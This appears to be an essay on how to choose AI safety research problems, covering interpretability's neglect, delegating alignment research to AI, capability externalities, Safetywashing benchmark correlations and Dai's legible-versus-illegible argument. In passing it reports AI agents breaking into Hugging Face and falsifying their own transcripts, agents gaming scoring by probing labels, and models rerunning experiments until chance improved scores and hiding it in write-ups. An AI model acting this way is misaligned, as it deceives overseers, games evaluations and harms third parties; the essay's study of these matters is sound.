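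Outside Anthropic, interpretability tools have been slower to reach the people who need them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. Henry reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. METR could not query the main model, so the investigators might have had no chance to use interpretability tools, but people had developed them for this kind of case.

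### When interpretability stopped being neglected

By 2022, it was wrong to call interpretability as a whole neglected. Academics had published thousands of papers on explaining models, and that year Hendrycks and Woodside gave transparency their lowest score for both neglectedness and tractability. The claim was still reasonable for mechanistic interpretability, a much smaller branch, but it became hard to defend during 2024, after Anthropic's first major results with sparse autoencoders had drawn in researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from more than a dozen organisations.

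Suppose ten people worked full time on the mechanistic branch at the start and 120 by 2025, which is about McAleese's figure for interpretability. With logarithmic returns, a newcomer in 2025 added a twelfth as much as one at the start, unless the work had become more important or more tractable. Better models made it more tractable because they began to show behaviour worth explaining, such as recognising tests, which had been a largely theoretical worry before 2025. It is doubtful that this made up for a twelvefold increase in staff, particularly for sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of the effort.

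Some people did change their minds about the field's size, or had never accepted the original claim. Hendrycks left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. After Google DeepMind's announcement, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed it on a culture of genius worship around Olah. His published ratings from 2022 show that this was more than hindsight. But he had expected both crowding and little progress, so we can't tell from the outcome which worry was the better guide.

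Google DeepMind considered crowding in its decision on autoencoders, weighing the technique's usefulness against how much the field was spending on it. But it was experiments that persuaded the team, which doubted it could have reached the same conclusion with any confidence without them. The team also found it hard to say whether too many people were working on full reverse-engineering. It thought researchers, including its own members, stay in that work because they like elegant methods and satisfying puzzles. If so, neglect may have been more a reason people gave for joining than the reason they stayed.

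The team then used the same argument to recruit for its new approach, which it called "the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability". The claim is plausible when the approach is compared with other interpretability research. But many safety researchers who have never worked on model internals also study misbehaviour with prompts and written reasoning, so they should be counted when judging how neglected the approach is. The essay partly addresses this by telling researchers to choose problems where their particular skills help. Even within interpretability, the claim was weaker after a year, since Anthropic's team had moved in a similar direction.

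### Where the useful tools came from

The tools with the clearest results mostly came from research with narrow aims. Building a probe or a steering direction requires only examples with and without the concept of interest. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and probes that detect it with little enough computation to run on a large scale. A company could use such a monitor without knowing how the cheating arises in the model.

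Natural language autoencoders have mixed origins. They keep the central idea of the sparse autoencoder, that a good description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild it, but they use a paragraph of text instead of thousands of features. Several of the people who built them, including Lindsey and Joshua Batson, had worked on the ambitious programme. Sparse autoencoders came directly from the attempt to resolve superposition, and they remain useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for.

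The attempt at full explanation therefore produced trained people, some working tools and one important idea, which is more than a reader of Ségerie's critique would expect. The amount of the field's effort that went into it is harder to justify. Google DeepMind believes its progress in 2024 would have been much faster if it had tested autoencoders on useful tasks from the beginning. Those tests needed no new theory, and one team ran enough of them within about a year to change its plans, so the field could have learned the same thing with far fewer people.

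## Which problems can be left to future AI systems

Even an important, tractable and neglected problem can be a poor use of a researcher's next three years if an AI system will soon solve it better and for less money. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 outsourcing filter was based on this idea, which matters more now that AI agents do research, including alignment research.

Leaving a problem for later makes sense if future AI systems will do the work better than people can today, if people can trust those systems with it, and if the systems will finish before anyone needs the answer. Suppose, for example, that there is an 80% chance that AI becomes good enough at the work, a 50% chance that people can then trust it, and a 75% chance that a trusted system finishes in time. The chance of safe delegation is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%. If a solution is worth 100 units and early work matters only when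 delegation fails, solving the problem now is worth 70 units. If the chance of safe delegation rises to 90%, solving it now is worth only 10 units, and a researcher would do better to solve a problem worth 20 units that nobody can delegate.

The same numbers show why the argument favours research on trust. Suppose there are twenty such problems. If the chance that people can trust the AI rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of safe delegation rises from 30% to 36%. That gain is worth 6 units per problem, or 120 in total, which is more than the value of solving any one of the problems directly. But this total is correct only if one kind of trust covers all twenty problems, and much of the later debate is about whether it does.

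### Philosophy with a deadline

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued for postponing some work. He reasoned that a discovery is valuable to the extent that the world gets it sooner than it otherwise would. Someone who proves a theorem ten years early gives the world ten years' use of it, which may be worth little if the theorem has no urgent application. Bostrom called the situation "philosophy with a deadline" and suggested that thinkers leave some of the eternal questions to more competent successors while working to make sure there will be such successors.

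In its agenda of the same year, MIRI used the argument to identify the problems that people could not postpone. The two uses are compatible, but they suggest different approaches to the question of what AI should value. If a trustworthy AI could work out what people would want after careful reflection, nobody would have to finish moral philosophy first. Bostrom discussed this approach as "indirect normativity". But people would have to decide whose wishes the AI should start from and what counts as careful reflection. If they got this wrong, the AI might have no reason to correct the mistake.

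### OpenAI makes delegation the plan

*Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out OpenAI's plan to solve the alignment problem by delegating research to AI. They thought it would be very difficult to find a solution that works however capable AI becomes. They proposed instead to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. They expected this system to be easier to align than one much smarter than people, because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing the system's work.

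The plan depends on the claim that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". OpenAI had some evidence that AI could help with evaluation. When a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, people found 50% more flaws on average. A person can confirm a flaw in a summary by looking at the original text, but has no such text to consult when an AI concludes from experiments on small models that a more capable one will be honest.

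Leike and his co-authors acknowledged that the least capable system that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without the solution it was supposed to find, and that AI assistance could amplify the assistant's own faults. They also said that the question of whom AI systems should be aligned to was important but outside the scope of their essay.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team in which Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would try to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to scale up its work. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, a deadline Leike gave as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power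 it had secured by then.

The team chose its research topics based on the need for trust. It planned to use AI to help people judge difficult work, which researchers call scalable oversight, and to study how a model applies what it has learned to tasks that nobody can supervise. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. To test its methods, it would train some models to be misaligned and check that the methods detected them. In its announcement, the team called alignment a machine learning problem and left related social questions for joint work with experts from other fields.

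### Training a strong model with a weak one

The team's best-known experiment dealt with supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves, although no such AI existed. They let a small model play the part of the people:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
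2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best score it could be expected to reach.

They then measured how far the student had risen from the teacher's level towards that best score:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has closed half of the gap. Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect a student to outdo its teacher, because a large model may already be able to tell whether code does what a user asked. The teacher's labels would then only have to get the model to use that knowledge. But a student could also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes.

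| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Attempts to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size helped |
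| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | A chain of models did not help |

The last task matters most for current methods, because reward models perform it in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. Students with much weaker teachers often got worse as training continued, because they learned the teacher's errors. Stopping at the right moment would have helped, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this mathematically, showing that the teacher must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels does harm.

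The experiment was also easier than the real problem in two ways. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, which already included examples of people performing at the level the researchers wanted from it. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting human judgement, which could make it easy for them to give the answer a person would approve of even when that person is mistaken, whereas GPT-4 had less reason to learn how a small model goes wrong.

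Delegation plans usually rely on a chain, in which each generation of AI helps align a slightly more capable one. The chess result is encouraging because several small steps worked better than a single large step. But a chain brought only small gains on the language questions, and Burns and colleagues did not think this simple version would be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

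### The end of the Superalignment team

The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said nobody had clearly defined the promise. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year.

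Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and staff forced the board to reverse its decision, but another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever did not return to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. He and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

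An outsider who took the pledge at face value in 2023 would have expected scalable oversight to become very crowded, and might have chosen a different problem to work on. A company's public promise is therefore weak evidence about future effort when the work brings in no revenue and nobody outside the company can check the accounts. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage also held up the team's more ambitious ideas, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to what the full programme could have achieved.

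### Trusting an AI researcher's work

After the team disbanded, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended its plan more fully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compared two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out the whole solution themselves, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argued that anyone able to complete the first route could also complete the second, because such an AI is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.

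He is probably right about that comparison, but it does not show how much time the AI researcher would have. Much alignment work resembles ordinary machine learning, so a system good enough to speed up one would probably speed up the other. If AI alignment researchers do a year's work each month but dangerous systems arrive after two months, they complete only two years' work. Carlsmith considered lack of time one of the most serious ways the plan could fail, and thought developers might have to hold back capabilities to give alignment work enough time.

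He also separated using an AI researcher from handing over to it. People can let AI do nearly all the work and still review it and step in when they see a problem. How well they can do so depends on the kind of research:

- **"Number-go-up" research:** a reviewer only has to ask whether a measured score improved. Research on AI capabilities has many problems like this.
- **Normal science:** reviewers judge experiments, predictions and mathematics by well-established methods. Carlsmith put much of alignment research here.
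- **Conceptual research:** neither experiments nor formal proof can settle the question, so reviewers have to think about it. His examples outside alignment were philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

Carlsmith proposed automating the experimental work first. Many AI experimenters could then test ways to supervise AI, predict its behaviour and detect deception, and people could use the best methods when they delegate conceptual work. If this succeeds, only a small part of alignment research has to come before delegation.

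Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more doubtful. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a more capable model.

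Combining evidence from many studies is another task that may be hard to leave to future AI systems. Suppose ten studies find a new model safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 30%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI also share their training and may share its blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

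Science usually recovers from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them without disaster. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken assessment if it leads a company to release a dangerous system.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about whether an AI's good performance on research that people can check predicts good performance on research that they can't. Carlsmith thinks careful study of the AI's behaviour can be powerful evidence that it does, provided the AI is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure how well an ability carries over to a task whose results nobody can judge. They suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, or on finished research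 too recent for the AI to have seen.

### What AI researchers have done so far

Mathematics is the clearest case of research that people can now delegate to AI. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day after finding the proof, they had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has to trust the author of such a proof, but people still have to check that it proves the theorem they meant.

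AI systems have also done well on alignment problems that have a numerical score. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the 2023 experiment with weak teachers, later helped automate the same line of research at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

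Some of that success came from fitting the test. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some learned the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and programming questions. But when the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

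In a follow-up, Anthropic asked Claude to train models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public benchmarks. On deception, it closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The version Anthropic released had closed 72%.

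This is the most direct evidence so far that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, but it covers only faults that people have already noticed and built benchmarks for. Anthropic acknowledged that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Companies have commercial reasons to fix many visible faults, so automation may help least with the problems that outsiders have most reason to worry about.

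AI agents have done worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 for running the model. The papers' original authors then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the original authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half the money unspent. The original authors judged both of the agents' papers to be clear rejections, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

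The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, but a run with a second model failed in nearly all the same ways. The AI systems that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This supports OpenAI's 2022 premise, because finding the faults was easier than fixing them.

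Research can be hard to automate even when its results can be scored numerically. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method that could match a recent human one neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still fell short of it.

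The agents in Anthropic's first study had an easier search because each training run took less than two hours and known methods left most of the gap open. Owen and Bye, by contrast, asked for a real advance over an already strong method. A clear score lets people detect failure, but an AI also needs frequent feedback and room for improvement to succeed by trial and error.

Other tests also suggest that current systems are fast assistants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Fable 5 to speed up a training program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and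 none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Owen and Bye found AI far from automating the field but described recent progress as exceptionally fast, so all this could change quickly.

### Questions of value and philosophy

The delegation argument has drawn effort towards scalable oversight, the study of how training carries over to new tasks, and the detection of deception. Questions about what AI should value, and on whose behalf, have received much less attention in these plans. Another reason for this is that few experiments can address value questions, and work on them brings little commercial reward.

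In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expected AI to compress a great deal of technological progress into a few years, and to bring problems beyond misalignment, such as new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and the moral status of digital minds. They agreed that people could leave many of these to aligned superintelligence, but argued that some would arise before such a system exists and that some opportunities to act would close early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on rules for sharing resources in space while nobody knows who will be able to take the most.

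Their test is how soon a question needs an answer, however philosophical it is. By this standard, population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, can mostly wait as long as nobody makes an irreversible decision that depends on it. The question of whose instructions an AI should follow cannot wait, because developers answer it in practice each time they release a model, even if they have no theory to justify their choice.

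Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raises a problem that comes before both. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists difficulties that he thinks AI developers and policymakers have yet to recognise, including AI that manipulates people's values and the corrupting effect of the power AI may give them. He hopes AI advisers will help people understand these difficulties. Many are philosophical, so this would require AI systems that are good at philosophy, and Dai thinks this need is also neglected.

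One reader doubted that anyone could improve an AI's philosophical ability faster than its general ability, because both consist largely of reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion. If so, AIs may get better at philosophy without special effort. But nobody has a test for moral philosophy comparable to those for mathematics and programs, where developers can tell when an AI's reasoning has gone wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were poor at recognising when they had settled a question, and they answered criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again. An AI with those habits could write persuasive philosophy and still mislead people who couldn't check its answers independently.

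The shift towards oversight looks right, and recent events have strengthened the case for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every eight hours they work themselves. In June 2026, the agents were still doing less than the staff. Nobody can read all of that work closely, and Owen and Bye's experience suggests that people cannot trust agents' own accounts of it. But oversight research has produced less impressive results. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress so far, despite considerable effort, in training AI for tasks whose results people are bad at judging.

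The shift away from value questions is harder to defend as a whole. It was reasonable to postpone questions whose answers nobody needs yet, and AI proofs suggest that AI can also do much of the mathematics in agent foundations once people have chosen the definitions. But the case for postponing philosophy depends on AI becoming good at it and on people being able to tell. Research on how to judge an AI's philosophical reasoning should therefore be among the first priorities, along with oversight. Some money is available for such work, since OpenAI made its grant to the Alignment Project partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

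## When progress on a safety problem may speed up deployment

A problem can be important, tractable and neglected, and still be a bad choice if solving it does harm. The solution may make AI systems more powerful in general, which brings forward the dangers that safety researchers want to prevent. It may also persuade companies and governments to release a system that is still dangerous in other ways. Soares and Fallenstein were worried about the first risk in 2014, when they selected only problems focused on alignment. Critics of RLHF later raised both concerns.

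### The capability-externality test

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside rated research problems on the three-factor test and also asked how progress on each would affect AI in general. They called any boost to general abilities, such as reasoning and planning, a capabilities externality, and recommended only areas where that boost would stay minimal even if many researchers joined.

Hendrycks and Woodside judged that honesty could be improved largely without advancing capabilities. They defined an honest model as one that outputs only what it believes, and distinguished this from truthfulness, which usually combines honesty with accuracy and well-judged confidence. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but inaccurate if it believes this, and dishonest if it knows the capital is Canberra but wants to please a user. Training the dishonest model to report its belief doesn't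 add to its knowledge, whereas making a model more accurate is ordinary capability research. They noted that honesty research might still advance capabilities, because a lie detector could uncover knowledge that a model had hidden and help developers use it.

A system that learns people's preferences about tasks also learns to be more competent, because people who compare two summaries, for example, tend to choose the one from the smarter model. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore preferred to teach models about lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality, which have little bearing on how to write a good summary.

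The test can be too strict because it doesn't weigh safety gains against capability gains. Suppose one project reduces risk by 1 unit and adds nothing to capability. Another reduces risk by 10 units but brings dangerous AI forward by a week, which adds 2 units of risk. The second project reduces risk by 8 units overall, but the test would select the first. The best defence of the test is that researchers judge this trade-off poorly in their own work. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal for a project on this question, says that nobody seems to have studied it systematically, and that researchers may be relaxed about it partly because they want to continue their work. But its author had passed up ambitious capability projects out of caution and each time saw someone else do the work soon afterwards, which suggests that one person's restraint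 often delays capability work very little.

### Measuring which safety scores follow capability

Hendrycks also had the idea for a study that replaced some of these judgements with measurements. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything that general capability did not already explain. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting advances in capability as progress on safety. Their main analysis used 26 chat models:

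1. They collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of those scores that best separated the models. It captured about 71% of the variation between them and became each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

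Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar value is hard to tell apart from another capability test. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
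| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
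| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Many also tracked the amount of computing power used in training, so a company could raise its "safety" scores by training a larger model. The MT-Bench result is consistent with the 2022 conclusion about task preferences.

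Small changes in a test greatly changed how its scores correlated with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks some questions that the accompanying text does not answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, compared with 0.77 for questions that the text does answer. BBQ included the answerable questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind cited higher scores on them as evidence of safety.

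The choice of formula matters too, as calibration shows. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for miscalibration to a penalty for being unable to separate right answers from wrong ones:

Brier score = (share correct − stated confidence)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. Lower scores are better. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model that is 90% sure and right 80% of the time scores better, at 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.20 when Ren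 and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and results.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities, the number of safety researchers working on the problem understates the effort going into it. Even if only ten of them study how to stop models repeating misconceptions, everyone who makes models more capable is also raising the score. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. By their figures, sycophancy was a better choice in 2024 than misconceptions, unless far more researchers were already working on it.

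The correlations show how far safety scores rise with capability, but they do not measure capability externalities, meaning whether research on a safety problem makes AI more capable. Better general models recognise more moral considerations, for example, but teaching a model ethics might not improve its mathematics. A high correlation is a reason to expect a problem to shrink without special effort (though perhaps not by enough or in time), but it does not show that working on the problem is dangerous.

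A benchmark can also be a poor measure of the problem. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY to study scalable oversight because the questions are hard for a human or a weaker model to judge. More capable models answer more of them correctly, but that does not show that a supervisor could catch a capable model giving wrong answers on purpose. Ren and colleagues concluded that work on scalable oversight tends to be capability research under another name, but their evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the field's usual datasets cannot distinguish better oversight from more accurate answers.

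### What later studies found

Later work on honesty supports the 2022 distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. Most leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests but often lied under pressure in the new one. Simple methods, such as adjusting internal representations, made models more honest. Scaling had therefore not solved the problem of honesty, but researchers could make progress on it.

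*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. Safety problems that are unrelated to capability can also be unrelated to one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared benchmarks that had passed the Safetywashing test and found that many barely correlated with one another, except for three that all measured resistance to jailbreaks. Progress on one of these problems is therefore little reason to think the others need less work.

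*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the later comparisons, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. BBQ was again a problem, because its accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so a funder who saw good BBQ scores could wrongly conclude that bias needed no more attention.

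Correlations from a few models can be badly misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. The share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with the same test. The headline score also has a more basic fault, because a program that calls every record unsafe would get 0.69, beating five of the 21 models scored in the paper, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

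These results strengthen the case for measuring the correlation with capability instead of guessing it, but they also make a single correlation less useful for choosing a problem. The correlation can change with the scoring rule or the set of models, and even a reliable one doesn't show how companies will respond to a better score.

### Dai's argument about legible problems

Better safety can hasten the release of an AI system without making it more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside recognised this, but thought the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, made it the centre of an argument about which problems to choose. His reasoning has five steps:

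1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a very advanced AI, or allow its release, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved. Dai calls such problems legible.
2. They may well go ahead despite problems that are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai calls these illegible.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle and brings release forward.
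4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, some of which could be catastrophic.
5. Researchers and funders are likely to miss the same problems that leaders miss, so illegible problems also tend to be neglected.

Dai concluded that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems (those that leaders already understand) has "low or even negative expected value". He thought that making an illegible problem legible was almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution, and usually better than attacking it directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they do not recognise. Direct work that was useful can become harmful once leaders understand the problem, since solving it then removes an obstacle to release, and researchers should consider moving to something else at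 that point.

The idea came to him when he wondered why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. He realised he wanted philosophers to work on problems that leaders did not yet understand.

Whether extra work on a safety problem helps can depend on what sets the release date. Suppose researchers will need six years to solve a legible problem and five to solve an illegible one. If leaders wait for the legible solution, they release the system in year six, when both problems are solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in four years, leaders release the system in year four, a year before the illegible problem is solved. But if competition will force a release in year four anyway, the extra researchers only help, because the system is released with one unsolved problem instead of two.

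The inference that illegible problems are neglected is weaker than the rest of the argument. Leaders may fail to understand a problem that hundreds of researchers study, or understand one that hardly anyone works on. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a page introducing an interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that "aren't on almost anyone's radar". This makes neglect part of the definition, whereas Dai's original argument requires only that decision-makers fail to see the problem.

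### Would leaders wait?

Many replies to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* disputed the assumption that leaders hold back a system because of problems they understand. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders to release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. More recent evidence supports these replies. In 2026, companies were offering models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs, even though cheating by AI agents is a well-known problem.

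Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problem that would delay release, such as a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons. This keeps the argument intact but limits it to fewer problems, and a researcher has to know which ones would stop a company. One commenter doubted that Anthropic would slow down over a poor specification of how its models should behave. The commenter expected that without Carlsmith's help, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

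Leaders may tolerate faults in today's models because the likely harm is limited, so their present behaviour is not conclusive. They might be more careful with a system that could kill millions of people. But anyone who expects them to be that careful must also explain why competition would not prevent it.

Working on a legible problem can delay release. If every new defence against jailbreaks fails, for example, policymakers have a reason for caution. Dai's argument is about problems that get solved, but researchers often cannot tell in advance whether they will solve one.

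### Prerequisites, degrees and good reasons for neglect

Dai anticipated the reply that solving legible problems can be a prerequisite for solving illegible ones. He attributed a version of this argument to Christiano, who had defended RLHF as preparation for aligning systems that people cannot supervise directly. Dai questioned how promising those later methods were, and asked whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter went further and argued that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, giving RLHF as the main example.

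Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai acknowledged when he simplified it to two categories. If leaders partly understand a problem, trying to solve it may be the best way to explain it to them, because the work produces examples and measurements. Legibility depends on the audience too. Some researchers find it obvious that people could gradually lose power to AI systems that do what they are told, while others see no problem once alignment works. An argument that has convinced every specialist may still need years of work before it convinces a minister.

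Some problems may become legible without help. A commenter compared Dai's reasoning with a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who chose projects by asking how technical work now could improve the safety plan of a company close to building transformative AI. On this view, companies will notice many dangers as their systems improve, and researchers should have solutions ready by then. Dai is less confident that leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems. Both approaches direct researchers to problems that companies are missing, but they differ on which problems those are.

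Obscure problems may also be neglected for good reason. A problem can be hard to explain because it is subtle, or because there is no convincing way in which it would cause harm. Some commenters thought that most of the philosophical problems could wait until people had an AI that accepts correction. Dai had assumed that the legible and illegible problems he compared were otherwise equal, including in tractability. Another commenter objected that they seldom are, because researchers can often demonstrate a legible problem in a working model and test remedies. The best time to work on a problem may therefore be just after it becomes legible, though the commenter granted that it would then be less neglected.

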